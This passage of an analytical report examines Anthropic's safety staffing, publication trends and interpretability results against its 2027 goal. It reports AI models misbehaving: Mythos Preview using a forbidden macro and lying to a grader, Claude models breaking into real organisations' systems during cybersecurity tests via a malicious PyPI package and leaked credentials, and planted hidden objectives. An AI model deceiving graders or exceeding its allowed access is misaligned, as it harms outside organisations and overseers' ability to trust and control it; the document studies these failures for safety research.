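In his 2022 version of the analysis, he had assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew linearly. The table applies both assumptions to Anthropic. It uses the total staff figures given earlier, and the percentages show safety staff as a share of those totals.

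| | Late 2023 | End of 2024 | September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All staff | 300 | About 940 | About 2,000 |
| Safety staff, if always 40 | 40 (13%) | 40 (4%) | 40 (2%) |
| Safety staff, if growth was linear from one person in 2021 | About 20 (7%) | About 30 (3%) | 40 (2%) |

The safety share falls by 85% under the first assumption and by about 70% under the second. Neither fall is a finding about Anthropic, because only the 40 in the last column is an estimate of real staff. Assuming that safety staff grew at the same rate as the company would give a constant share of 2% from the same data.

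McAleese's estimate of growth across the whole field has a related weakness. He fitted a curve showing that technical safety staff grew by 21% a year, but his model keeps each organisation's size constant, so all the growth comes from new organisations. If Anthropic had hired 200 safety researchers in 2024, the model would have backdated them all to 2021 and shown no growth from them in 2024. One commenter compared the 21% with a guess that the capabilities field was growing by 30–40% a year. The comparison may be right, but a method that leaves out hiring at existing organisations is likely to understate recent safety growth.

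When a commenter who remembered the field in 2015 said that McAleese's number for that year was too high, McAleese agreed and blamed his model's assumption of constant size.

### Why 40 is probably too low

Another commenter was surprised that the count of safety researchers was so low for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that he might be underestimating both because they had grown quickly. He also said that a company might have many employees who work on safety some of the time, which would add to its full-time equivalents without adding anyone to a safety team.

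Anthropic's own team sizes support the commenter. The Interpretability team had 17 people in April 2024 and planned to keep growing, and the Frontier Red Team had about 15 in September 2025. Those 32 people would leave eight of the 40 for the whole Alignment team and anyone the Interpretability team hired in the 17 months between those dates.

McAleese may have left the red team out. That would leave 23 people for alignment, which still looks too few. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists at least eight safety teams at Anthropic, including separate ones for alignment evaluations, stress-testing, control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) and Claude's character. If Interpretability hadn't grown since April 2024, the other seven would have had about three people each. Some of these teams may well be that small, but it is hard to believe that all of them are.

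A third commenter noticed that McAleese had revised his estimates for past years upwards, and inferred that his current count was probably missing people who would be added in later versions. The commenter reasoned that the true total could be 50–100% higher. The same adjustment would give Anthropic 60 to 80 people.

In his reply, however, McAleese attributed part of the revision to assuming constant size instead of linear growth, which raises the estimates for past years even though he counted no additional people. Much of the rest came from adding organisations, which doesn't show how many people he missed at Anthropic.

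### How far the definition moves Anthropic's share

The table compares the two counts, using both plausible totals for Anthropic's staff. The third row splits the 170 people left over from Olson's count between Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the ratio of McAleese's figures, 40 to 30.

| Basis | Safety staff at Anthropic | Share of 2,000 (September 2025) | Share of 3,100 (March 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
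| McAleese's figure | 40 | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| The same, raised by 50–100% | 60–80 | 3–4% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Olson's remainder, divided 40 to 30 | About 97 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Olson's remainder, with 30 for Google DeepMind | About 140 | 7% | 4.5% |

The share of Anthropic's staff counted as working on safety varies by a factor of up to 3.5 depending on who counts as safety staff, and by a factor of about 1.5 depending on the date of the headcount. A critic quoting 1.3% or a defender quoting 7% could cite a real outside count.

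The effect of the definition is clearest at OpenAI, where McAleese counted 15 technical safety researchers and Mentat counts roughly 200 safety staff. This difference accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap between the two totals. Mentat's number presumably includes people who work on misuse, policy or the safety training of products. If so, a similar count of Anthropic would include much of its Safeguards organisation and would not be comparable with the 17 people on the Interpretability team in 2024.

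McAleese's figure is the better one for that comparison. Interpretability alone made up about 3.9% of Anthropic's staff in April 2024. Even if his count of 40 is doubled to 80, interpretability and alignment together made up only about 4% in September 2025. The narrow share must therefore have fallen, unless Anthropic had almost no alignment researchers in April 2024 or the real number in September 2025 was well above 80. This is only weak evidence of a fall, because it is quite possible that McAleese's method missed more than half of the company's safety researchers, and the 3.9% is itself uncertain.

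A wiki estimates that Anthropic has about 50 interpretability researchers and 265 safety researchers. It gives no published source, so these figures are not evidence, however many other websites repeat them. The 265 would also be hard to reconcile with Olson's total of 373 if OpenAI had about 200. The 50 is easy to confuse with the 2024 estimate by Olah and his colleagues, which covered mechanistic interpretability positions worldwide.

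### What Anthropic was hiring for in March 2026

Job advertisements avoid some of these problems, because a company has to publish them and usually names the team. They are also about new staff, who make up most of Anthropic's employees. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed the openings at several AI companies in early March for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

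They found that "go-to-market" roles, meaning sales and related work, had risen from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in a year and had become the company's largest hiring category. Technical staff who help customers adopt AI accounted for much of the increase, rising from 5% to 11% of openings. Research made up 12%. OpenAI's go-to-market share had similarly risen from 18% to 28%, and research made up only 7% of its openings.

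Denain and Hutcheson warn that job openings don't show how many people already do that work. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One advertisement for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none.

The last of these warnings matters a lot for the 12% figure. A company might post 100 advertisements, 12 of them for research. If each research advertisement leads to three hires and each of the others to one, the company hires 36 researchers out of 124 people, or 29%. A company could easily have a gap like this between its advertisements and its hires if it runs one permanent advertisement for research engineers but a separate one for each sales job in each city.

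The rise in go-to-market's share of openings from 17% to 31% is more reliable than either number alone. If sales advertisements lead to unusually few hires, they probably did so in both years, so the error mostly cancels out of the comparison. Denain and Hutcheson give no earlier figure for research. The share of all openings outside go-to-market fell from 83% to 69%, and if research's share fell in proportion, it would have been about 14% a year earlier. That would be a modest decline, and the number of research openings could still have risen because the company was growing so quickly.

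Anthropic added roughly 3,300 people in the year to September 2026. If 12% were researchers, it hired about 400 researchers. To keep a 3.9% share of staff, the Interpretability team would have needed to add about 130 people, or a third of all new researchers. This seems unlikely, because Anthropic was also hiring for alignment and across capabilities research.

Epoch's analysis therefore gives decent evidence that research as a whole was becoming a smaller part of Anthropic, which would lower safety's share of all staff. It doesn't show how safety's share of research changed, because Denain and Hutcheson didn't separate safety openings from capabilities openings. They mention several openings for people to build reinforcement learning environments, where models practise tasks and receive rewards. The Universes team makes very realistic settings for training agents on long tasks, which is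 close to the kind of training that worries Hubinger most. A company could do such training responsibly if it also hired enough people to study the results.

### Advertisements for the safety teams

The most informative safety advertisement is Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, which was online in January 2026. In it, Anthropic said it was actively hiring researchers and engineers, described the Interpretability team as "fast-growing", and called interpretability one of its "core research bets on AI safety". The most recent work it mentions is the company's March 2025 study of the mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The text was therefore probably written after that study was published, and the growth it describes may well overlap with the period after Amodei set the 2027 goal.

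A "fast-growing" team could still be a falling share of the company's staff, because even a team that doubled in a year would have grown more slowly than the company. Recruiters also have a reason to use the term, since people like to join growing teams.

The same advertisement shows why counting listings is risky. Anthropic says in it that the team has no open manager positions and is only collecting expressions of interest, so a count of every page on the jobs board would include a vacancy that doesn't exist. The lack of manager vacancies is perhaps slight evidence against very rapid growth, because a team that doubles usually needs more managers, but Anthropic could have already filled those jobs or promoted people from within.

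The evidence for the Alignment team is thinner. The phrase "a quickly growing group" in its advertisement for researchers comes from a standard introduction to the company, which also appears in the interpretability advertisement and presumably in advertisements for jobs outside research. The only evidence for the Frontier Red Team is Heaton's undated list of seven openings.

Saved copies of Anthropic's jobs board could provide much better evidence. A researcher could take a copy from each month since April 2025, remove expressions of interest and duplicates for different cities, sort the research openings by team, and track how safety's share changed. If interpretability and alignment had gone from 30% of research openings to 15%, those teams would have needed about 2.4 times as many hires per advertisement, relative to other teams, to keep the same share of new researchers. The method would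 miss people who transferred between teams or joined without answering an advertisement, which may be common among senior researchers.

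## Publications and author lists as a measure of research effort

Anthropic's publications are dated and go back to 2021, so they cover years for which nobody outside the company knows its team sizes. Finke (2026) used such publications to estimate what share of the research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind was about safety, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*. The share appeared to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, roughly the opposite of what their reputations suggest.

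### Finke's analysis

Lennart Finke collected 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, 59 OpenAI posts from 2016 to 2025, and 233 papers from a Google DeepMind index that starts in 2023. He gave the titles to a language model, which estimated the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no, so a title rated 51% likely to be about safety counted fully and one rated 49% didn't count. For each company, he then fitted connected line segments to estimate how the chance that a publication was about safety changed over time.

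He called Anthropic's decline "very robust" and the biggest surprise in the data. Safety's share also rose slightly at Google DeepMind. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from "the 2023 era", and that someone judging only current output might rank the company equal to OpenAI.

Finke himself offered an innocent explanation, that the people working on capabilities, such as the Claude Code team, might have started to publish more while safety's share of the research stayed the same. He thought the study's biggest fault was that it counted every post equally. When he reposted it on the forum LessWrong, he added that the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, and called his work an accurate measurement with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know.

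The overlap weakens the evidence for the ranking of the companies more than the evidence for the decline at Anthropic, but "very robust" is still too strong for a finding based on 86 posts, or about 17 a year. If 60% of one year's posts were about safety, a 90% confidence interval for that year alone would extend about 20 percentage points either way, or 33 points for OpenAI, which has about six posts a year. Fitting a curve narrows these ranges by using data from neighbouring years, but it can't correct for posts missing from the data.

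### Posts the scraper missed

A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that Finke's program seemed to read only Anthropic's main research page, while many alignment posts appear only on a separate site. The commenter used Claude to compile a list of 15 examples, all dated November 2024 or later on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. The omission therefore lowers the safety share mainly at the end of the period, which would create or exaggerate a decline.

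Twelve of the entries are research posts from 2025. If, to use invented numbers, Finke's data had contained 40 Anthropic posts for that year, half of them about safety, adding the twelve would raise the safety share from 50% to 62%. Finke accepted the criticism, published the model's classifications and said he would have to make a second version. He does not seem to have published one yet.

Titles are also a poor guide to a post's subject. "Project Fetch", a post on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team blog, describes an experiment on how much Claude helped Anthropic staff work with a robot dog. The title doesn't suggest safety, and even someone who read the whole post might be unsure whether to count it as safety research.

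The main research page has also broadened. Of the ten most recent publications on Anthropic's *Research* page in mid-2026, three were about the economy, three about robots or drones, and one about AI agents in biology. These posts lower safety's share of publications even if safety research continues as before, so Finke's innocent explanation is quite plausible.

### Research that companies keep private

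Another commenter objected, more seriously, that companies publish little of the work that improves their best models, so nobody can learn from publications how they divide their effort. Finke replied that he expected at least the successful results to appear after about six months. The commenter disagreed and thought only private data could answer the question.

The effect can be large. If *s* is safety's true share of research, *p* the fraction of safety research a company publishes, and *q* the fraction of other research it publishes, then

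published safety share = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

Suppose safety is 20% of research, and the company publishes 60% of its safety work but only 5% of everything else. Safety then makes up 75% of its publications. If the company starts publishing 15% of its other work, that share drops to 50%, even though staffing hasn't changed.

Secrecy also affects comparisons between areas of safety research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 safety papers that the same three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. They noted that companies can publish interpretability work fairly freely, while some work on resisting attacks is safer to keep private because it could help attackers. Interpretability may therefore account for a larger share of safety papers than of safety staff.

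Publication counts also depend on which venues are included. *How Much of ML Research Is About AI Safety* classified papers at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 and found Anthropic's name on 51 safety papers, behind OpenAI with 74 and Google DeepMind with 107. The study didn't cover reports or blog posts, and Anthropic's Interpretability team publishes its major papers on its own website.

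### Posts by team

Anthropic's research pages give a running total of posts for each team. The earlier of the two snapshots below must have been taken on or after 6 July 2026, because it features Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), published that day.

| Team | July 2026 or later | September 2026 or later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | 50 | 50 |
| Frontier Red Team | 38 | 41 |
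| Interpretability | 35 | 35 |
| Societal Impacts | 30 | 24 |
| Engineering | 30 | 30 |
| Economics | 28 | 28 |
| Science | 20 | 21 |

The first three teams, which make up the middle count, wrote 53% of the posts in the earlier snapshot and 55% in the later one, but their share of Anthropic's staff must be far smaller. Engineering presumably employs far more people than Interpretability but writes fewer posts, because publishing is not its main job.

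The totals aren't a complete record either. The Societal Impacts total fell by six between the snapshots, so Anthropic must have removed posts or moved them to other teams. The Alignment total of 50 is well below the 78 posts on the Alignment Science Blog by July 2026, although a few of those are announcements or other teams' work.

That blog had 6 posts in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 37 in 2025. It carries early findings that the team doesn't think warrant a full publication, so some of the increase may reflect a lower standard for posting. There were 19 more posts by July 2026, about the same pace as in 2025, while the company was growing by a factor of 2.7 a year. This is slight evidence that alignment research was growing more slowly than the company, but a team can easily double in size without doubling its posts. Some posts also take far more work than others. For one post, Anthropic had experts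 spend over 3,000 hours attacking a defence against jailbreaks, while another only released the data from an earlier paper.

### The six directions of 2023 in recent publications

Publications are better at showing whether anyone is working on a direction at all. The table sorts published topics into the six directions from *Core views*. The matches are approximate because Anthropic doesn't label its posts this way.

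| Direction | Examples | Presence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Models trained to answer questions about their own internal activity (2025) | Strong |
| Scalable oversight | Drawing out a model's skills without human labels (2025); AI agents that study how weak models can supervise strong ones (2026) | Moderate, under new names |
| Process-oriented learning | Breaking questions into smaller ones (2023); testing whether written reasoning is honest (2023 and 2025) | **Hard to find** |
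| Understanding generalization | Tracing outputs to training data (2023); traits that pass between models through hidden signals in data (2025) | Strong |
| Testing for dangerous failure modes | Deceptive models that survive safety training (2024); 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours (2026) | **Strongest** |
| Societal impacts | Survey of nearly 81,000 users; reports on economic use (2026) | Strong, now shared with Economics |

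The term "process-oriented" doesn't appear in any title or summary on the Alignment Science Blog. The closest match is a July 2023 paper in which researchers had a model split questions into subquestions, which made its written reasoning more faithful to how it reached its answers. Later work mostly tests the reasoning that models already produce. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that reasoning models' written steps don't always reflect their actual reasoning. That would be a good reason to abandon a method that depends on people approving a model's steps, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have cited it as one.

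Another possible explanation is that the company does this research but keeps it private, because rewarding a model for good steps could make it more capable as well as safer. The gap in publications adds to the doubt that Hubinger's 2025 list raised, but it doesn't show that nobody is working on this direction.

Most work on scalable oversight now goes by other names. The phrase last appears in a title on the blog in November 2022, before *Core views* came out, but work on unsupervised elicitation and weak-to-strong supervision deals with the same shortage of reliable human judgment.

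The clearest change is a shift towards studying dangerous failure modes. None of the blog's six posts from 2023 is about deception, sabotage or tampering, but eight of the eleven from 2024 are. Hubinger described his stress-testing group's job as trying to prove that "we are in a pessimistic scenario", if that is true. The shift fits an Anthropic staff member's 2023 prediction that more projects would target pessimistic scenarios.

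Delaney and colleagues found only one paper on model organisms from the three companies, and thought this area might progress slowly without outside funding because companies had little incentive to work on it. But between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic's blog carried at least seven posts that used model organisms. They also found no papers on controlling untrusted AI systems, a topic Anthropic has since published on. Neither control nor Anthropic's recent work on confining dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that developers can remove or switch off has a clear place among the six directions.

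### Authors of the interpretability papers

Author lists name real people, so they might seem to offer a way to estimate the size of the Interpretability team. Four of the team's best-known papers are described here. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted readable features from a very small model, and in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) covered how features combine to produce an answer, and its full author list appears in the references of Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues described a method for turning a model's internal activity into text.

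| Paper | Date | Authors | Marked as main authors | Names not on the earlier papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bricken and colleagues | October 2023 | 24 | 5 | |
| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | 26 | 2 | 14 |
| *Circuit Tracing* | March 2025 | 27 | Not given in the reference | 9 |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | May 2026 | 20 | 3 | 15 |

The number of authors barely changed and then fell, while the company grew from about 300 people to perhaps 3,600. The fall doesn't show that the team shrank, because author counts don't match the only known team size. In April 2024, Anthropic said its Interpretability team had 17 people, and a paper published the next month had 26 authors. Unless the team hired extremely quickly, about nine of those authors were from outside it.

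The 2023 paper's statement of contributions shows how this happens. One author's listed contribution was importing a public dataset. Four others helped with infrastructure or operations, labelled features, or commented on the draft. Many more colleagues joined a "Feature Party" to explore the results and were thanked but not listed as authors. Even the number of authors is uncertain, since the paper's suggested citation has 25 names and its byline has 24.

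Later papers may have the opposite problem. *Circuit Tracing* shared two thirds of its authors with the two earlier papers, but the 2026 paper shared only a quarter with the previous three. A growing team that runs several projects at once would produce this pattern, because each paper would include a smaller part of the team. High turnover or more work with other teams would also produce it. The 2026 paper, for example, lists Hubinger, who leads alignment work.

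Counting every different name on a year's papers would include people on separate projects, but it would also include more outsiders. The 2023, 2024 and 2026 papers list Anthropic as their only affiliation, but that affiliation doesn't distinguish permanent staff from temporary researchers. In its June 2026 interpretability update, Anthropic credited one project to its Fellows programme and named three authors and a separate editor.

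The rules for credit also vary. The 2023 and 2024 papers mark "core contributors", while the 2026 paper marks authors who contributed equally. The fall from five main authors to two is therefore weak evidence that fewer people did most of the work.

Finke suggested that a better study would use preprints and perhaps weight them by number of authors. Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton and colleagues, on its own site in May 2024, but a preprint did not appear until May 2026. A study that made both changes would count the paper as 26 people's research from 2026.

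## Research results measured against the 2027 goal

By early December 2026, interpretability could uncover some hidden problems in AI models, but in published results it fell well short of reliably detecting most of them. An automated auditor using a method Anthropic introduced in May 2026 found a model's planted motive in at most 15% of attempts when it couldn't search the training data. When Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic found out by searching records of what the models had done. Its researchers used interpretability afterwards to help explain the models' behaviour.

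### Features and circuits

Anthropic's work in 2023 and 2024 relied on sparse autoencoders, which were a way around superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a larger model's activations, the lists of numbers that make up its internal state. It converts an activation *x* into a much longer list *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list. Training minimises

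‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ*fᵢ*

where *x̂* is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises using many entries at once, with λ setting the balance. Each entry is a feature, which researchers label by looking at the text that activates it.

Some features were surprisingly subtle. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and another for genres of music that express discontent. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature affected its behaviour.

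Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, is a method for studying how a model combines features, which a list of features doesn't explain. It replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from features, then maps which features influenced which others on a given prompt. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

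Anthropic's researchers wrote in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledged that the substitute reproduces the model imperfectly, so part of each map is unexplained error, and that the maps leave out what determines which earlier words the model attends to. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to work through. That is acceptable for investigating one strange answer but far too slow for screening a model for most of its problems.

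### The return to neurons

In 2026 several researchers argued that it was wrong, or at least an exaggeration, to consider individual neurons unreadable, which was why sparse autoencoders had seemed necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features, and used those neurons to trace circuits directly.

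In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence for superposition, such as an image-model neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He blamed much of the confusion on the design of one early model and on weak tools. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function.

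*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog on 23 November, examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in an open Llama model adds the word "John" in response to questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

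*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons were useful. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered by further training. Neurons need no extra training before use, which is an advantage for a team that has to inspect a new model every few months.

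A model can still be hard to understand even if each of its neurons is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token (a word or part of one) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An auditor who can understand any single neuron still has far too many to read, so most of the reading would have to be automated.

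### Finding a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is the best-known test of whether these tools can find a problem. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, the system that grades answers during training.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fake Oxford study of 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared. These ranged from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

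Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The successful teams had access to the model's internals and its training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The three-in-four success rate doesn't establish that the 2027 goal is close, because with only four teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 95%, and all of them examined the same flaw.

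Access to the training data makes it hard to credit the result to interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that in later experiments, automated auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the altered model's own data but failed with one trained on data that left out the fake study. The tool may therefore have helped mainly by finding training documents that revealed the flaw. That could still be useful, but when training produces a flaw by accident, there may be no document that explains it.

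### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoid the need to interpret features one by one. Researchers make two modified copies of the model they want to study. One copy turns an activation into a short passage of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. They train both copies to make the rebuilt version match the original, scoring them by

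1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't reward the text for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle invent a private code. To discourage this, the researchers started them off with summaries written by Claude. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the finished explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so they apparently depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

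The researchers then gave an automated auditor the model with the planted objective, but no access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor found the objective 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement on a hard task, but the auditor still missed the objective in at least 85% of attempts.

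Two details make the result look weaker as evidence about detection. NLAs helped the auditor work out the motive behind the odd behaviours but didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours it found. The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. The NLA in the test read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had located a relevant feature. The explanations from NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through never mentioned reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose.

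Neither test measures a false-alarm rate, because neither included a clean copy of the model that an auditor could wrongly flag. The closest measure comes from using NLAs to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any explanation referred to an evaluation.

| Test | Flagged or found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
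| Planted objective, human teams | 3 of 4 | Not measured |
| Planted objective, automated auditor without training data | 12–15% with NLAs, under 3% without | Not measured |
| Signs that the model recognised a coding benchmark | 26% of problems | Under 1% of ordinary Claude conversations; 4% of internal coding sessions |

The 4% comes from two of 50 sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations, so the mistakes are understandable. The 26% is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how often the model really recognised the benchmark. In a test that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, NLAs flagged fewer responses than the number in which Claude openly wrote that it suspected a test, apparently because the sampled tokens missed the relevant passages.

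NLAs also tend to invent details, though they usually get the theme of a text right. For example, an NLA might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Researchers therefore trust a claim more if it recurs over several tokens, and they try to confirm it by other means. NLAs also require a lot of compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so reading every token becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens, and AI agents routinely produce far more than that.

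The 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours that Anthropic described in 2026 would be a much better basis for a planted-flaw test of the 2027 goal than a single model with a bias toward chocolate.

### Reading what a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic took a different approach in its study of a "global workspace" in language models. The name comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes some information widely available for speech and deliberate thought, while most processing stays out of reach. The study found a similar division in language models, which can report and reason with a privileged set of concepts while a much larger amount of processing happens automatically.

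The researchers found these concepts with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages many of these tables to get one conversion for each layer of the model. Each conversion turns an activation into the words the model is poised to use. Some positions in a text give very noisy results that spoil the average. In October, Anthropic described an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

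Anthropic also published outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in which Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. The replication makes the method more credible than one tested only by its inventors. But the findings are about how models work, and they don't measure how often the lens catches problems. A tool that reads the workspace might miss a harmful tendency that operates through automatic processing.

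### Use in release assessments

Anthropic used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, NLAs indicated that the model kept internally representing the user as a Russian speaker, well before the user mentioned vodka. This led researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

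In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLAs suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that, and circuit tracing supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

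In a more worrying case, Mythos Preview had to complete a task during training without macros, which are shortcuts for generating code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it had not. NLAs showed it reasoning about how to mislead the grader, but none of that reasoning appeared in its written output.

In all three cases, a careful reader could have spotted the bad behaviour without looking inside the model. Interpretability revealed the cause or motive, which is useful because a harmless bug and a deliberate trick need different fixes. A model's unspoken awareness of being tested is a better example of detection through interpretability, because the outputs alone may give no sign of it.

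Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term programme of fully understanding models' mechanisms. The team now concentrates more on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Work that takes 18 months would arrive in mid-2028, too late for the 2027 goal even if the deadline is the end of that year.

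### The break-ins of 2026

The incidents are the hardest test of the methods so far, because nobody introduced the flaw on purpose. Claude models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated organisations and stopped when it identified one of them as real.

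Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and identified the three incidents on 24 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything.

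The first search missed a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its own testing.

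Interpretability didn't detect any of Anthropic's four incidents. The company's pre-release audits, which by then included interpretability, had not indicated misalignment this severe either. The incidents count as misses in a record of problems found before and after release.

Interpretability helped a little more in explaining the incidents. In July, Anthropic treated them mainly as an operational failure, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. In September, it withdrew that view and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

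Most of the support for this came from ordinary behavioural experiments. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. In another experiment, stronger hints that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before.

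Evidence from inside the model also suggested that its statements about being in a simulation did not always match its internal state. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) NLAs indicated that it represented them as real. A second tool found traces of words like "probably" and "perhaps" in 11.6% of positions where the text confidently described a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Anthropic called these results inconclusive on their own and said it trusted written reasoning and follow-up questions more.

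That caution is justified. NLAs described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may reveal nothing hidden. For the research model, NLAs gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers where it carried on, and in none where it chose to stop. If it chose to stop only in the 15 remaining answers to the same question, there was nearly an even chance of finding no sign in those 15, even if rationalisation was equally common in both groups.

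### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda argued in 2025, partly in response to Amodei's essay, that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, though he had once believed it would. The usual case for looking inside models is that a deceptive one could pass any outside test. Nanda thinks people who make this case take the flaws of behavioural testing seriously but assume that researchers will overcome the flaws of interpretability.

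He considers those flaws fundamental. The tools introduce errors of their own, and failing to find deception doesn't prove that it is absent, because it might be in the part of the model that nobody has understood. One reader suggested that if researchers could understand 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part. Another replied that existing explanations covered about 20–50% of the tiny pieces of models they were meant to explain.

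Nanda still wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect safeguards, alongside reading a model's written reasoning, questioning many copies separately and setting traps. A weak method can help a lot if it fails in different cases from the others. In a hypothetical example, a monitor reading a model's outputs misses 20% of harmful acts and an interpretability tool misses 70%. Together they miss 14% if their failures are independent, but still miss 20% if the tool only catches what the monitor already catches.

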